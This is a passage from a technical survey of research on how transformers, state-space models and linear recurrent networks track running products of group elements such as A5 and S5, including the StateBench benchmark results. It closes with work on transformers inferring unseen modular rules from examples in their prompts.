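Transformers can also learn accurate solutions for sequences of moderate length. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 systems, using sequences of 100 inputs. On new sequences of that length, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99 percent accuracy for every system, including $A_5$ and $S_5$, though non-commutative groups needed more layers. On parity, the transformers' accuracy fell sharply on sequences longer than those in training, while an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, remained perfect. A transformer could also handle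 longer sequences once it had learned to write out each intermediate state and to attend mainly to recent positions, which in effect made it recurrent.

### The cost of a single hidden layer

A network with one hidden layer cannot build on partial products, so it has to combine all k elements at once. Marchetti and colleagues study this case with polynomial activations of degree k, such as $z^k$. Each neuron adds up k numbers $z_1, \dots, z_k$, one for each element, and applies the activation to the sum. The useful term in the result is the product $z_1 z_2 \cdots z_k$, the only one that involves every element. For two elements, the identity $(u+v)^2 - (u-v)^2 = 4uv$ isolates this product. For k elements, the same method uses every pattern of plus and minus signs, and the number of patterns doubles with each new element.

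For a cyclic group of size |G| and the activation $z^k$, the resulting width is

$$(k+1)\,2^{k-1}\left\lfloor \tfrac{|G|}{2} \right\rfloor.$$

Modulo 97, this gives 288 neurons for two numbers, 270,336 for ten, and about 528 million for twenty. Marchetti and colleagues' training runs were consistent with this growth. Narrower networks often found partial solutions with a low but nonzero loss.

The formula gives a width that is sufficient but not minimal, since Tian's mixed solution for two numbers needs fewer neurons. Marchetti and colleagues prove that the width of their networks must, in general, grow exponentially. This requirement depends on the activation function, because Huang and Li can add any fixed number of terms with two sine neurons in one hidden layer.

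Starting from very small weights, these networks learn one irrep at a time (together with its conjugate if it is complex), and the loss falls in steps. The order depends on how the experimenter encodes the group. In place of one-hot lists, Marchetti and colleagues allow any fixed list x of |G| numbers, which each group element reorders in its own way. Among the irreps that the network has not yet learned, the next one is the irrep ρ with the highest value of

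$$\frac{\lVert \hat x[\rho] \rVert^{\,k+1}}{(C_\rho\, n_\rho)^{(k-1)/2}}.$$

Here $\hat x[\rho]$ is the Fourier coefficient of the list, a matrix whose norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. $n_\rho$ is the dimension of the irrep, and $C_\rho$ is 1 for real irreps and 2 for complex ones. An irrep whose coefficient in the encoding has a large norm therefore comes early, and a high-dimensional one comes late.

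For one-hot lists the numerator is always 1, so the value depends only on the irrep's dimension and is higher for lower dimensions. In $S_5$, the sign irrep's value is twice that of the four-dimensional standard irrep for k = 2, but 512 times as high for k = 10. This may be why Chughtai et al., who trained only on pairs (k = 2), did not find the clear preference for low-dimensional irreps that they expected. He et al. found that more neurons in $S_4$ settled on high-dimensional irreps, but this formula predicts which irrep the network learns first, not how many neurons settle on each.

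More depth avoids the need for exponential width. Marchetti and colleagues combine copies of a network that multiplies two elements, each with a width of order $|G|^{3/2}$. A recurrent network can reuse one copy for k steps, and a deep network can arrange the copies in a tree with $\log_2 k$ layers. Marchetti and colleagues construct the weights by hand and do not prove that gradient descent finds them.

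### State-space models

A state-space model is a kind of linear recurrent network. It keeps a hidden state h and updates it with each input $x_i$ by

$$h_i = A_i h_{i-1} + B_i x_i.$$

The update from one state to the next is linear, so a computer can work out all the states in parallel. Merrill and colleagues prove that this advantage comes with a limit on what two popular designs, S4 (a model, not the group $S_4$) and Mamba, can compute. S4 uses the same matrix A at every step, so its state depends on powers of A. Mamba's matrices change with the input but are diagonal, so multiplying them only requires multiplying their diagonal entries. Constant-depth threshold circuits can do both calculations, which puts the two models in TC⁰ along with transformers. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, neither model can solve the word problem for $S_5$ for inputs of every length.

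The argument fails if $A_i$ can be any matrix that depends on the input. The model can then use the permutation matrix of each group element as $A_i$ and solve the word problem in one layer by multiplying these matrices. Merrill and colleagues call their version of this model IDS4.

They tested the theory on three groups of 60 elements: the commutative group $\mathbb{Z}_{60}$, the non-commutative but solvable group $A_4 \times \mathbb{Z}_5$, and the non-solvable group $A_5$. For each sequence length, they looked for the smallest number of layers that gave more than 90 percent accuracy. An ordinary recurrent network and IDS4 needed one layer for every group and length tested. On the two non-commutative groups, transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew. S4 and Mamba never needed more layers than the transformer, so they may still be better at approximate tracking.

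The theory predicts this growth for $A_5$ but not for $A_4 \times \mathbb{Z}_5$, whose word problem is in TC⁰. Merrill and colleagues suggest that the models either cannot represent a constant-depth solution or fail to learn one. Liu and colleagues' theorem suggests that transformers fail to learn one, although the solution in the theorem needs a width that grows with the sequence length. Later work on fixed precision suggests that Mamba cannot represent one.

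### Negative numbers and reflections

A model can track the parity of a bit sequence with a single number if it can multiply that number by −1. The state starts at 1, and each input x multiplies it by A(x). With A(0) = 1 and A(1) = −1, the state changes sign at every 1, so its sign gives the parity. Mamba allows only multipliers between 0 and 1. On a long run of 1s, its state approaches a limit and eventually stops changing because of rounding, while the correct answer keeps alternating. A model could instead count the 1s and take the remainder modulo 2 at the end, but the count needs more bits as the sequence grows.

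*Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) extends this result to matrices. With a fixed number of bits, no linear recurrent network can track parity at every length if all the eigenvalues of its matrices are real and nonnegative. Counting modulo 3 requires matrices whose products have non-real eigenvalues, such as a rotation by 120 degrees, because repeated multiplication by a real number, even a negative one, can alternate between at most two values. Every finite group with more than one element contains a cyclic group of prime order, so these two theorems imply that Mamba in its original form cannot track any such group at every length. Unlike the limit for $S_5$, this one does not depend on an unproved conjecture.

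The repair for parity is to stretch the allowed range from [0, 1] to [−1, 1], which costs no extra computation. Grazzi and colleagues trained models on sequences of up to 40 symbols and tested them on lengths from 40 to 256. The scores below are the best of three runs, scaled so that 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Model | Range | Parity | Modular arithmetic without brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
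| Transformer | – | 0.022 | 0.031 |
| Mamba | 0 to 1 | 0.000 | 0.095 |
| Mamba | −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.241 |
| DeltaNet | 0 to 1 | 0.017 | 0.314 |
| DeltaNet | −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.971 |

DeltaNet gains more on modular arithmetic because its matrices are not diagonal. They have the form $I - \beta k k^\top$, where k is a vector of length 1 that depends on the input. If β = 0 the state stays the same, and if β = 2 the matrix reflects it in the mirror perpendicular to k. The wider range of eigenvalues makes β = 2 possible. With $k = (1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, the reflection is

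$$I - 2kk^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

which swaps the first two entries of the state. A permutation that moves m objects is a product of at most m − 1 swaps, so reflections can produce any permutation, and an element of $S_5$ needs at most four.

The experiments of Grazzi and colleagues on $S_5$ agree with this count. When every input was a swap or the identity, a one-layer DeltaNet with the wider range learned the task completely. With arbitrary permutations as inputs, every model failed before length 30, even with five layers. Splitting each permutation into four input symbols gave DeltaNet four reflections per permutation, and the five-layer version then worked on sequences of up to about 50 permutations.

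### Several reflections for each input

In *DeltaProduct*, Siems, Carstensen and colleagues (2025) build the extra reflections into the layer by multiplying several DeltaNet matrices for each input. The running time grows in proportion to the number of matrices. In one-layer models trained on sequences of up to 128 permutations and tested on sequences of up to 512, two reflections per input were enough for $S_3$, and $S_5$ needed four.

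$S_4$ and $A_5$ also needed only two reflections, although counting swaps suggests three and four. $S_4$ is also the group of rotations of a cube, and $A_5$ that of a dodecahedron, and any rotation in three dimensions is a product of two reflections. A model trained on $S_4$ appeared to have found this solution. In one part of the model, both values of β were near 2 for all 24 permutations, and the vectors k lay almost entirely in a three-dimensional subspace.

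Stacking layers worked less well than adding reflections. Siems and colleagues prove that two layers of DeltaNet can track $S_3$, but in training, two layers did poorly and three were needed. Even five layers did not learn $S_4$.

In September 2026, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Complex KDA*, obtained a rotation at lower cost. They started from Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), a layer that several recent language models use. Its matrix is $(I - \beta kk^\top)D$, where D is a diagonal matrix that normally has only nonnegative entries. If D may also contain −1, it can reverse one coordinate, which is a reflection in a fixed mirror. Together with the free reflection from β = 2, this gives a rotation in a single update. In two dimensions, with $k = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$,

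$$(I - 2kk^\top)\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos 2\theta & -\sin 2\theta \\ \sin 2\theta & \cos 2\theta \end{pmatrix}.$$

For θ = 60 degrees, the result is the 120-degree rotation that counts modulo 3.

One such layer can track every finite group of rotations in three dimensions, and three layers can track any finite group. The paper also proves that neither one such layer nor one DeltaProduct layer with up to three reflections can track $S_5$. The proof assumes that the matrices never lengthen a vector and that each part of the state takes only finitely many values. Four reflections are enough, so four is the minimum for DeltaProduct under these assumptions.

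*Complex KDA* also compares other designs. For diagonal matrices with complex entries, *A Held-Out Transition-Pair Falsifier for Long-Horizon Non-Abelian State Tracking* (2026) reports a theorem by Shakerinava and colleagues. It says that k layers can track a group exactly when the group can be built up in k steps from commutative ones. The table gives the smallest number of layers that these results show to be enough when the number of bits is fixed:

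| Matrix for each input | $\mathbb{Z}_2$ | $\mathbb{Z}_3$ | $S_3$ | $S_4$ | $A_5$ | $S_5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal, entries from 0 to 1 | impossible | impossible | impossible | impossible | impossible | impossible |
| Diagonal, complex entries | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | impossible | impossible |
| One reflection (DeltaNet) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Complex KDA, or two reflections | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
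| Four reflections | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### Being able to represent a solution is not enough

In their KDA experiments, Siems and colleagues trained one-layer models on sequences of up to 32 permutations. The version with both changes still worked on much longer sequences from $S_3$, and its accuracy on $S_4$ declined only gradually. With just one of the changes, scaled accuracy on long $S_3$ sequences was about 0.2. A model that tracks only whether the product is even or odd would score exactly 0.2, because it has to choose at random among three permutations.

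The same layer can represent a solution for $A_5$, but ordinary training did not find it. A smaller model that started close to the hand-written solution learned the task and worked on longer sequences. It also had a different architecture and training schedule, so the starting weights may not be the only reason it succeeded. Similarly, two layers are enough in theory for complex diagonal models to solve $S_3$, but *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) notes that training often fails to produce a solution that holds on longer sequences.

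These richer linear models still run in parallel, because matrix multiplication is associative too. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (2026) proves that one design, PD, can solve the hardest problems in NC¹ while staying within that class, so logarithmic depth is enough to compute it. The main disadvantage of linear recurrent networks compared with transformers is that they have to fit everything they may need into a state of fixed size, whereas a transformer can look back at every earlier input. According to *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), this limits them on tasks that require a lot of recall.

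## How do trained sequence models track a running product?

Trained models often track a running product exactly up to some sequence length and only partly beyond it. Transformers mostly multiply neighbouring elements in rounds, and when this fails, they may still correctly track the part of the product that does not depend on the order of the elements. Linear recurrent networks can represent exact solutions, but small errors build up in their hidden states. Ordinary recurrent networks can correct such errors. An architecture's ability to represent a solution is therefore a poor predictor of the sequence length up to which a trained model stays accurate.

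### Two algorithms in transformers

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) generated a million sequences of 100 permutations from $S_3$ and $S_5$ and trained transformers to output the running product after each permutation. Most experiments started from Pythia-160M, a small language model already trained on ordinary text. The trained models fell into two groups.

Models in the first group use what Li and colleagues call the associative algorithm, the pairwise multiplication described in the previous section. Models in the second group use a parity-associative algorithm. They first compute whether the product is even or odd, which only requires counting the odd permutations, and then compute the rest of the product in pairwise rounds. Li and colleagues saw no sign that any model processed the sequence one element at a time or used the constant-depth method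 that exists for $S_3$.

Part of the evidence comes from probes, simple linear classifiers trained to predict the product, or only its parity, from the activity in one layer. In both groups, the maximum sequence length at which a probe could recover the product grew roughly exponentially with depth. In the second group, a probe could also recover the parity from an early layer. At that layer, the correct element of $S_3$ had a predicted probability of about one third, as expected if the layer encodes only the parity, since three elements share each parity.

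A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Li and colleagues also intervened. They changed the first permutation in a sequence, which changed the final answer, and then restored the original activity in one layer for the first t positions. If the model multiplies neighbours, a small t should be enough in early layers, because the first permutation has affected only the positions near it. In later layers, its effect reaches the final position from positions further along, so t should have to be larger. The t required grew exponentially with depth, as predicted.

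In the second group, this pattern appeared only when the original and altered products had the same parity. When the parities differed, restoring the earlier positions after about the fifth layer gave an answer with the wrong parity, because the final position had already received that parity. These models also had attention heads that concentrated on odd permutations. In one model trained on $S_3$, the strongest of these heads did so at 90 percent of the sequence lengths tested, while no head in the associative models did so at more than 6 percent.

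Li and colleagues caution that these patterns are necessary but not sufficient evidence that a model implements either algorithm exactly.

Models that differed only in the order of their training examples sometimes learned different algorithms. Architecture and starting weights mattered more than size. GPT-2 models learned each algorithm about equally often. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they were pretrained on text, and the parity version if they started from random weights. Training on parity first reliably produced the parity version, even in pretrained Pythia models. Training first on artificial documents in which certain elements of $S_3$ tended to occur together always produced the associative algorithm. Documents of uniformly random elements did not, so the statistics of the earlier data seem to matter.

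Both kinds of model were almost perfectly accurate on sequences up to about the training length, beyond which accuracy dropped abruptly. In the associative models, accuracy on the product and on its parity fell at the same length. In the others, parity remained accurate at longer lengths than the product did. The associative models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences and trained faster.

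### What remains when exact tracking fails

Parity is a special case of a more general partial solution. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, trained small transformers from scratch on sequences of 100 elements from many groups. The models gave the exact product only near the start of a sequence, and their accuracy then settled at a level that depended on the group.

To predict this level, suppose a model ignores the order of its inputs and so cannot distinguish ab from ba. These products differ by a commutator, $aba^{-1}b^{-1}$, and the commutators generate a subgroup. The cosets of this subgroup are the classes the model can still distinguish. In $S_4$ they are the 12 even and the 12 odd permutations. $A_4$ has three classes of four elements, and $A_5$ has only one class, so inputs without their order give no information about the product. If each class has f elements,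 a model that can determine only the class can pick the correct element with probability 1/f.

| Group | Elements | Class size f | 1/f | Measured accuracy, given the correct class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A_4$ | 12 | 4 | 25% | 25.00–25.02% |
| SL(2,3) | 24 | 8 | 12.5% | 12.45–12.49% |
| $S_4$ | 24 | 12 | 8.33% | 8.30–8.36% |
| $S_5$ | 120 | 60 | 1.67% | 1.65–1.66% |

SL(2,3) is a group of 24 matrices with entries modulo 3. Like $A_4$, it has three classes, so comparing the two supports class size as the explanation. The control was the commutative group $\mathbb{Z}_8$, whose classes contain one element each. The same transformer tracked its product with 99.26 percent accuracy. On $A_4$, one model predicted the correct class 99.96 percent of the time and spread its probability almost evenly over that class's four members.

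Zhang and Li prove that, for three or more inputs, these classes are exactly what a model can always determine without order. Reordering never changes the class. In the other direction, a model that ignores order must treat the products xyz and xzy alike. They differ by a commutator (up to conjugation), so no property that separates members of a class can survive. For uniformly random inputs from a finite group, Zhang and Li also bound how much the counts of the elements can help. If $C_t$ is the best possible accuracy on t elements without using their order, then

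$$0 \le C_t - \frac{1}{f} \le \left(1 - \frac1f\right)\sqrt{\frac{t+3}{2^{t+1}}}.$$

For $A_4$ the advantage over 25 percent is at most 0.7 percentage points after 17 elements and 0.01 after 30.

The proofs describe an idealized model, so Zhang and Li tested whether trained models ignore the order of their inputs. In 28 runs on seven groups, shuffling the earlier inputs hardly changed the predictions at positions beyond those the model tracked exactly. However, one transformer trained on $S_4$, with a different architecture and only odd permutations as inputs, tracked six classes of four elements each, which requires some information about order.

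Even after much longer training, five million updates in total, a transformer on $S_4$ still gave exact products for only about the first nine elements. Depth probably explains part of the difference from Li and colleagues' results. Zhang and Li's main model had four layers, which can combine at most 16 elements by multiplying pairs at each layer, while Pythia-160M has 12 layers.

The training signal may also be too weak to separate the members of a class. Examples whose answers are different members of the class push the weights in different directions, and at position 40, 97 to 99 percent of these pushes cancelled when averaged. But modifying the gradients did not help the models track longer sequences exactly, so Zhang and Li leave open whether the cancellation causes the failure.

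### Partial states in recurrent networks

Recurrent networks can learn partial solutions that do not work for models that multiply stretches of the sequence in pairs. Suppose a recurrent network tracking $A_5$ stores only where objects 1 and 2 are. If object 1 is in place 4 and the next permutation moves the object in place 4 to place 2, the network can update its record without storing where the other objects are. Now suppose a model that multiplies stretches stores only where each stretch moves the objects in places 1 and 2. If the first stretch puts object 1 in place 4, the model cannot compute where object 1 ends up, because it has not stored where the second stretch moves the object in place 4.

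Permutations that put objects 1 and 2 in the same two places form a right coset of a subgroup. Zhang and Li prove that the cosets of any subgroup can be updated one step at a time, but that combining arbitrary stretches of the sequence requires a normal subgroup, one whose left and right cosets coincide. The only normal subgroups of $A_5$ are $A_5$ itself and the trivial subgroup, which contains only the identity.

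The networks Zhang and Li trained fit this distinction. On $A_5$, all six recurrent networks in the successful runs (three LSTMs and three GRUs, a similar gated design) went through a stage in which they tracked the places of two objects. There are 20 possible pairs of places, each leaving three even permutations, and accuracy in this stage was close to one third. All six later became nearly exact, though one then lost the solution. In Zhang and Li's survey of standard transformers, every partial solution used a normal subgroup. They treat this as an observation about trained models, since their proofs don't rule out a transformer learning the other kind.

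They also located the partial state inside the recurrent networks. For each of the 20 cosets, they averaged the hidden states from when the product was in that coset. In four networks, the 20 averages lay in three dimensions, almost exactly at the corners of a regular dodecahedron, whose rotations form $A_5$. Each input rotated the averages as the corresponding element of $A_5$ rotates the dodecahedron.

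To test whether the networks used this information, Zhang and Li copied the hidden state's components in these few directions from one sequence into another. Over the next 50 inputs, 90.0 to 99.9 percent of predictions followed the coset from the donor sequence. Copying everything except those directions mostly left the original coset in place. This goes beyond the earlier evidence for cosets in two-element products because the intervention transfers a particular coset, which later inputs then update.

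### Do small errors disappear or build up?

A model that tracks the exact product can still lose it if its hidden state drifts. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* proves that linear recurrent networks cannot correct the drift that matters. In their update, $h \mapsto Ah + b$, neither A nor b depends on the hidden state h. (Mathematicians call such a map affine.)

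Take a series of inputs whose product is the identity, such as the same swap twice. An exact network must return the hidden state $c_g$ of every group element g to itself. For any two elements,

$$A(c_g - c_{g'}) = (Ac_g + b) - (Ac_{g'} + b) = c_g - c_{g'}.$$

Here A and b describe the whole series, which therefore leaves every direction that separates two group elements unchanged. An error δ in such a direction also stays the same, since $A(c_g + \delta) + b = c_g + \delta$, and new errors add to it. A nonlinear network can avoid this buildup because its update can pull nearby hidden states towards each $c_g$.

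The paper trained 13 recurrent designs on sequences of up to 60 elements and tested them on sequences of up to 1,000. The table shows the longest length at which the best run stayed at least 90 percent accurate, first for one layer and then for two. A dash means the model did not master the training lengths.

| Model | $\mathbb{Z}_2$ | $\mathbb{Z}_6$ | $S_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | – / 60 | – / 60 | – / – |
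| Mamba, range −1 to 1 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 100 / 200 | 100 / 200 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 1,000 / 1,000 | – / 100 | – / 200 |
| Gated DeltaProduct | 1,000 / 1,000 | 400 / 200 | 400 / 200 |
| Token-gated RNN | 1,000 / 700 | 300 / 400 | 500 / 1,000 |
| Ordinary RNN (tanh) | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |

All but the last model are linear in the sense of the theorem. Parity ($\mathbb{Z}_2$) is a weak test, because an error can change sign at every step without growing, and two possible answers leave plenty of room between them. The token-gated network's 1,000 on $S_3$ shows that a linear model can track a product for a long time without correcting errors. The results are the best from a search over settings and seeds, so they don't show how reliably training finds such solutions.

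A second experiment added noise to the hidden state at step 20. In the nonlinear networks, the resulting error shrank by several orders of magnitude within tens of steps. It also shrank in the Mamba variants, but only because their whole state decays, including the information about the product.

The paper also measured the ratio of the spread among hidden states for the same product to the smallest distance between the average states for two different products. Among linear models on $S_3$, the step at which this ratio first reached one half correlated strongly (0.87) with the length at which accuracy failed. The models typically failed somewhat later, when the spread was about as large as the distance. The kind of nonlinearity mattered little. Models with tanh, ReLU, maximum or minimum all reached length 1,000 on $S_3$, while those with layer normalization, which rescales the whole state,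 failed.

Parallel training becomes harder, however, once the update depends on the hidden state.

### Teaching a transformer to update its state

A transformer can look back at every input, so training does not force it to keep a compact record of them or to update one consistently. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) adds a second training goal that encourages both. A small extra network receives the transformer's final hidden state at one position and the next input symbol, and must predict the next hidden state. The extra network is not needed after training.

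If both this prediction and the usual next-symbol prediction are perfect, each hidden state must contain everything about the past that helps predict the future. Teoh and colleagues prove this by working backwards from the end of the sequence. Intuitively, one can decode a symbol from the hidden state, use it to compute the next hidden state, and continue without looking at the earlier inputs. In a word problem, the current product is the only part of the past that affects later products, so the hidden state would have to encode it.

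Teoh and colleagues report that their method does better than ordinary training on tests of world modeling, reasoning and planning. For $A_5$, the method can make a transformer more likely to learn a solution that works on longer sequences. It cannot remove the theoretical limit on transformers with a fixed number of layers, because it leaves the architecture unchanged.

### Four levels of state tracking

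Group word problems cover only some of the changes that a model must track in a program or a story. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* therefore divides state tracking into four levels, each containing the one before. Its benchmark, StateBench, turns each sequence into a problem at every level, so the number of variables and the positions of the assignments stay the same across levels. The sequences have between 8 and 64,000 assignments.

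The paper first trained models with 275 million weights on sequences of up to 256 assignments. It also tested four commercial models (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna), which had to write out the final state:

| Change to a variable | Transformers trained on the task | Gated DeltaNet trained on the task | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set once: `let x = 4` | fail beyond training lengths | accurate to 64,000 | strong |
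| Overwrite: `x = 2` | fail beyond training lengths | accurate to 64,000 | strong |
| Update from itself: `x = x + 5`, modulo N | fail beyond training lengths | accurate to 64,000 | fall to chance on long inputs |
| Swap: `x, y = y, x` | do not fully learn the training lengths | accurate at training lengths, then fails | fall to chance on long inputs |

On swaps, Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues kept working on sequences up to about ten times the training length, but the version without them failed on sequences longer than those in training. The commercial models fell to chance between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads). Two open models with 7 billion weights, Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid, were at chance on swaps at every length, though they did well when variables were set once and reached about 90 percent when variables were overwritten.

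Wording also affected the open models' scores, sometimes greatly. When each variable was set only once, small models were nearly perfect with one format and near chance when the same problem was described in terms of spreadsheet cells. A low score can therefore reflect trouble reading the problem as well as trouble tracking the values.

Gated DeltaNet did better than earlier theory suggested. Even without negative eigenvalues, it handled updates modulo N at 64,000 assignments. Grazzi and colleagues had proved that such a network cannot track parity, but their proof assumes exact multiplication. The StateBench paper constructs one that can, by relying on how the computer rounds each result. Its trained networks also stayed accurate for far longer than those in the error-control experiments. They had been trained on longer sequences. Rounding may also matter, since it makes the update no longer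 exactly linear, but neither paper tests this explanation.

### Is $A_5$ the right test?

*Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) argues that $A_5$ has become less useful for comparing new architectures. Some linear recurrent networks already solve it almost perfectly. It also tests a closed world, in which the same five objects exist from start to finish and every change is explicit. Text and code introduce new people, objects and variables, and a reader often needs to know a relation, such as who now has the book.

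Li and Merrill base this argument partly on a comparison of Olmo 3, a transformer, with Olmo Hybrid, which combines attention with recurrent layers. The hybrid predicted most kinds of words better, especially content words such as nouns and verbs. Its advantage almost vanished where the text repeated an earlier passage, and the transformer was better at closing brackets in a controlled test. The hybrid was also better at recalling which of two entities had a given attribute, but the attributes never changed, so that test measures memory for fixed facts more than the ability to track updates. Li and Merrill hypothesize that the hybrid does better because it keeps a better record of the discourse.

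A second objection is that most experiments give the model the correct product after every element, whereas a language model learns from text that shows the state only occasionally. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) turned permutations into logs of Python sessions, in which commands rearrange variables and an occasional print statement shows one value, and trained models to predict the next symbol.

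Among models with 280 million weights trained on up to 64 commands, only DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues learned to track $S_5$ reliably and continued to do so on longer logs. A transformer and DeltaNet without negative eigenvalues did not. After fine-tuning, a pretrained transformer with about 600 million weights lost track of swaps as print statements became rarer, and it failed on full permutations unless a print statement followed every command. In the successful DeltaNet, one part of one layer did the tracking. It kept β near 2, the value that produces a reflection, and limiting β in that part alone sharply reduced accuracy.

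Siems and colleagues then describe a problem that group tasks leave out. Suppose a program swaps b and c with probability one half, then prints b, which turns out to have its old value. A reader can infer that c does too. A linear network that stores a probability for each variable and value can set the printed entry to 1, but it cannot rescale the entry for c, which stays at ½. If the program repeats these steps, the entry falls to ¼, then ⅛, and after about 150 repetitions it rounds to zero in standard 32-bit arithmetic. A nonlinear network can rescale its probabilities after each print statement. The argument covers two natural ways of storing the probabilities, so it does not rule out every linear network, but success on $A_5$ may overstate how well linear networks would track the state of a real program.

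Barrington's theorem provides a theoretical defense of group tasks. As Li and colleagues point out, it lets one translate many other state-tracking problems into products in $S_5$, which makes $S_5$ a good test of what an architecture can express. Results on $S_5$ are weaker evidence about trained models, which may never learn the translation. Li and colleagues also leave open whether language models use the same algorithms for situations described in ordinary language.

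The error-control paper makes a more modest claim, that group tracking is a necessary but not sufficient test. A model that must follow variables through a long program has to keep and update an exact state. Group tasks isolate that ability, whereas richer tasks would also involve reading comprehension and background knowledge. Because the correct state is known at every step of a group task, researchers can measure drift directly.

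StateBench adds some evidence from real code by counting the steps in Python functions at which changing a variable could alter the final output. The functions come from CruxEval, a test of code understanding. Many had very few such steps, but many others had a very high share, as do StateBench's problems with self-updates and swaps. Because both kinds of problem score high, the count cannot show how often real code needs the swaps that make $S_5$ hard. The poor results on swaps do answer part of Li and Merrill's first objection, because a task that some specialized networks solve can still expose failures in widely used language models.

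## Can a transformer infer an unseen modular rule from examples in its prompt?

A transformer can infer an unseen modular rule from a few examples in its prompt if it has trained on enough other rules of the same form. This is in-context learning, because the model's weights stay fixed while it processes the prompt. The method it uses depends on the family of rules, and it can sometimes answer correctly without inferring the rule.

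### A rule hidden in the prompt

The group that wrote *Grokking Modular Polynomials* set up the basic experiment in *Learning to grok* (He, Doshi and colleagues, 2024). Each rule has the form

$$z = ax + by \bmod p,$$

and the pair (a, b) identifies it. A prompt lists triples (x, y, z) that all follow one rule, and ends with an x and a y whose z is missing. It never states a and b, which change from prompt to prompt. In the attacks on LWE, by contrast, all samples share one secret, which the transformer can absorb into its weights.

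Suppose the rule is ax + by modulo 7, and the prompt shows that (1, 1) gives 5 and (1, 2) gives 1. Raising y by 1 changes the answer by 1 − 5 = −4, so b is 3 modulo 7. Then a = 5 − 3 = 2. For (3, 4), the rule gives 2 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 18, which is 4 modulo 7. Two examples are enough unless one input pair is a multiple of the other. For example, (2, 2) always gives twice the answer for (1, 1), so it adds no information.

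He and colleagues mainly used p = 29, which gives 841 rules and 841 input pairs. Two random examples determine the rule about 96 percent of the time, and each prompt contained 32. They withheld some rules from training and, separately, some input pairs. A network can handle new inputs under a known rule by identifying which of its training rules the prompt follows. If the rule is new, the network has to work out the answer from the examples, because none of its training rules fit.

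### How many rules, and how many layers?

He et al. chose the training rules in groups of four, combining two values of a with two values of b. Each group, such as (2, 3), (2, 5), (4, 3) and (4, 5), forms a rectangle in the table of all rules. They reasoned that a rule is easier to learn if the network already knows one of its coefficients. Each batch also contained every training rule equally often, with the same inputs for each rule. Without these measures, the loss usually stuck at about 3.0, not far below the 3.37 from guessing.

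An unseen rule can then reuse familiar coefficients. If (2, 5) and (4, 3) are training rules, (2, 3) takes a from the first and b from the second. It is also the sum of (4, 1) and (5, 2) modulo 7. On the input (3, 4), these two rules both give 2, and the sum is 4, as before. The rectangles are meant to make training easier, but building rules by addition doesn't require them, because any two rules that are not multiples of each other generate all the rest.

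The transformers had two, four or six blocks, each consisting of an attention layer and a small two-layer network, and were trained for 200,000 steps. With six blocks, they began to solve new rules when trained on about 256 rules, or 30 percent of the total. Their accuracy on the training rules fell at the same point, which suggests that they changed method. They needed more training rules for the larger moduli 37 and 47.

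A model needed at least two transformer blocks to infer new rules, and with 256 training rules, the two-block model still failed on them at the end of training. The six-block model's accuracy on new rules rose and then fell as training continued. Four-block models could also lose the ability, but more training rules or more training inputs prevented this. He and colleagues report the best of three runs, stopped early, so their thresholds show what is achievable, not what a typical run achieves.

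*A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (Qchohi and Rossi, 2026), a follow-up with four runs per setting, supports a more cautious conclusion. Qchohi and Rossi trained six-block transformers on 32 to 512 of the same rules. Models trained on at least 256 rules were highly accurate on new rules if the inputs had appeared in training. When the inputs were also new, the models succeeded only at the highest rule counts, and only with a well-chosen share of training inputs. Qchohi and Rossi also estimated how much predictions vary among sets of weights that fit the training data about equally well. This variation dropped sharply at 256 and 512 rules, so a researcher could use it to detect generalization without knowing the right answers.

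### Why the ability can fade

With longer training, a transformer can lose its ability to solve new rules because memorizing the training rules gives a slightly lower training loss. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compares trained transformers with two ideal predictors. The memorizing predictor predicts as if the prompt follows one of the training rules, while the generalizing predictor allows for every possible rule. The memorizing predictor fits the training data better but is more complex, since it has to store each rule. In the paper's account, training favors simple solutions early on, and the difference in loss matters more as training continues. A network with enough rules to store can therefore generalize at first and then shift to memorizing.

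Memorizing gives only a small advantage in the modular task. After one example, about nine of the 256 stored rules still fit, compared with 29 of all 841 rules. Two independent examples are enough to identify the rule with or without memorizing. Memorizing therefore helps only at the very start of a prompt, and it does harm there when the rule is new. He et al. found that in models that memorized, the loss on new rules jumped after the first example, presumably because these models assigned high probability to a stored rule that happened to fit.

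Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found two thresholds in the number of training systems for a different task, predicting sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before. Below the first threshold, the memorizing circuit forms before the generalizing one. Between the two, the network generalizes for a while and then memorizes, and the delay before it memorizes grows steeply near the second threshold. Above the second, the network can't store all the training systems, so it keeps generalizing.

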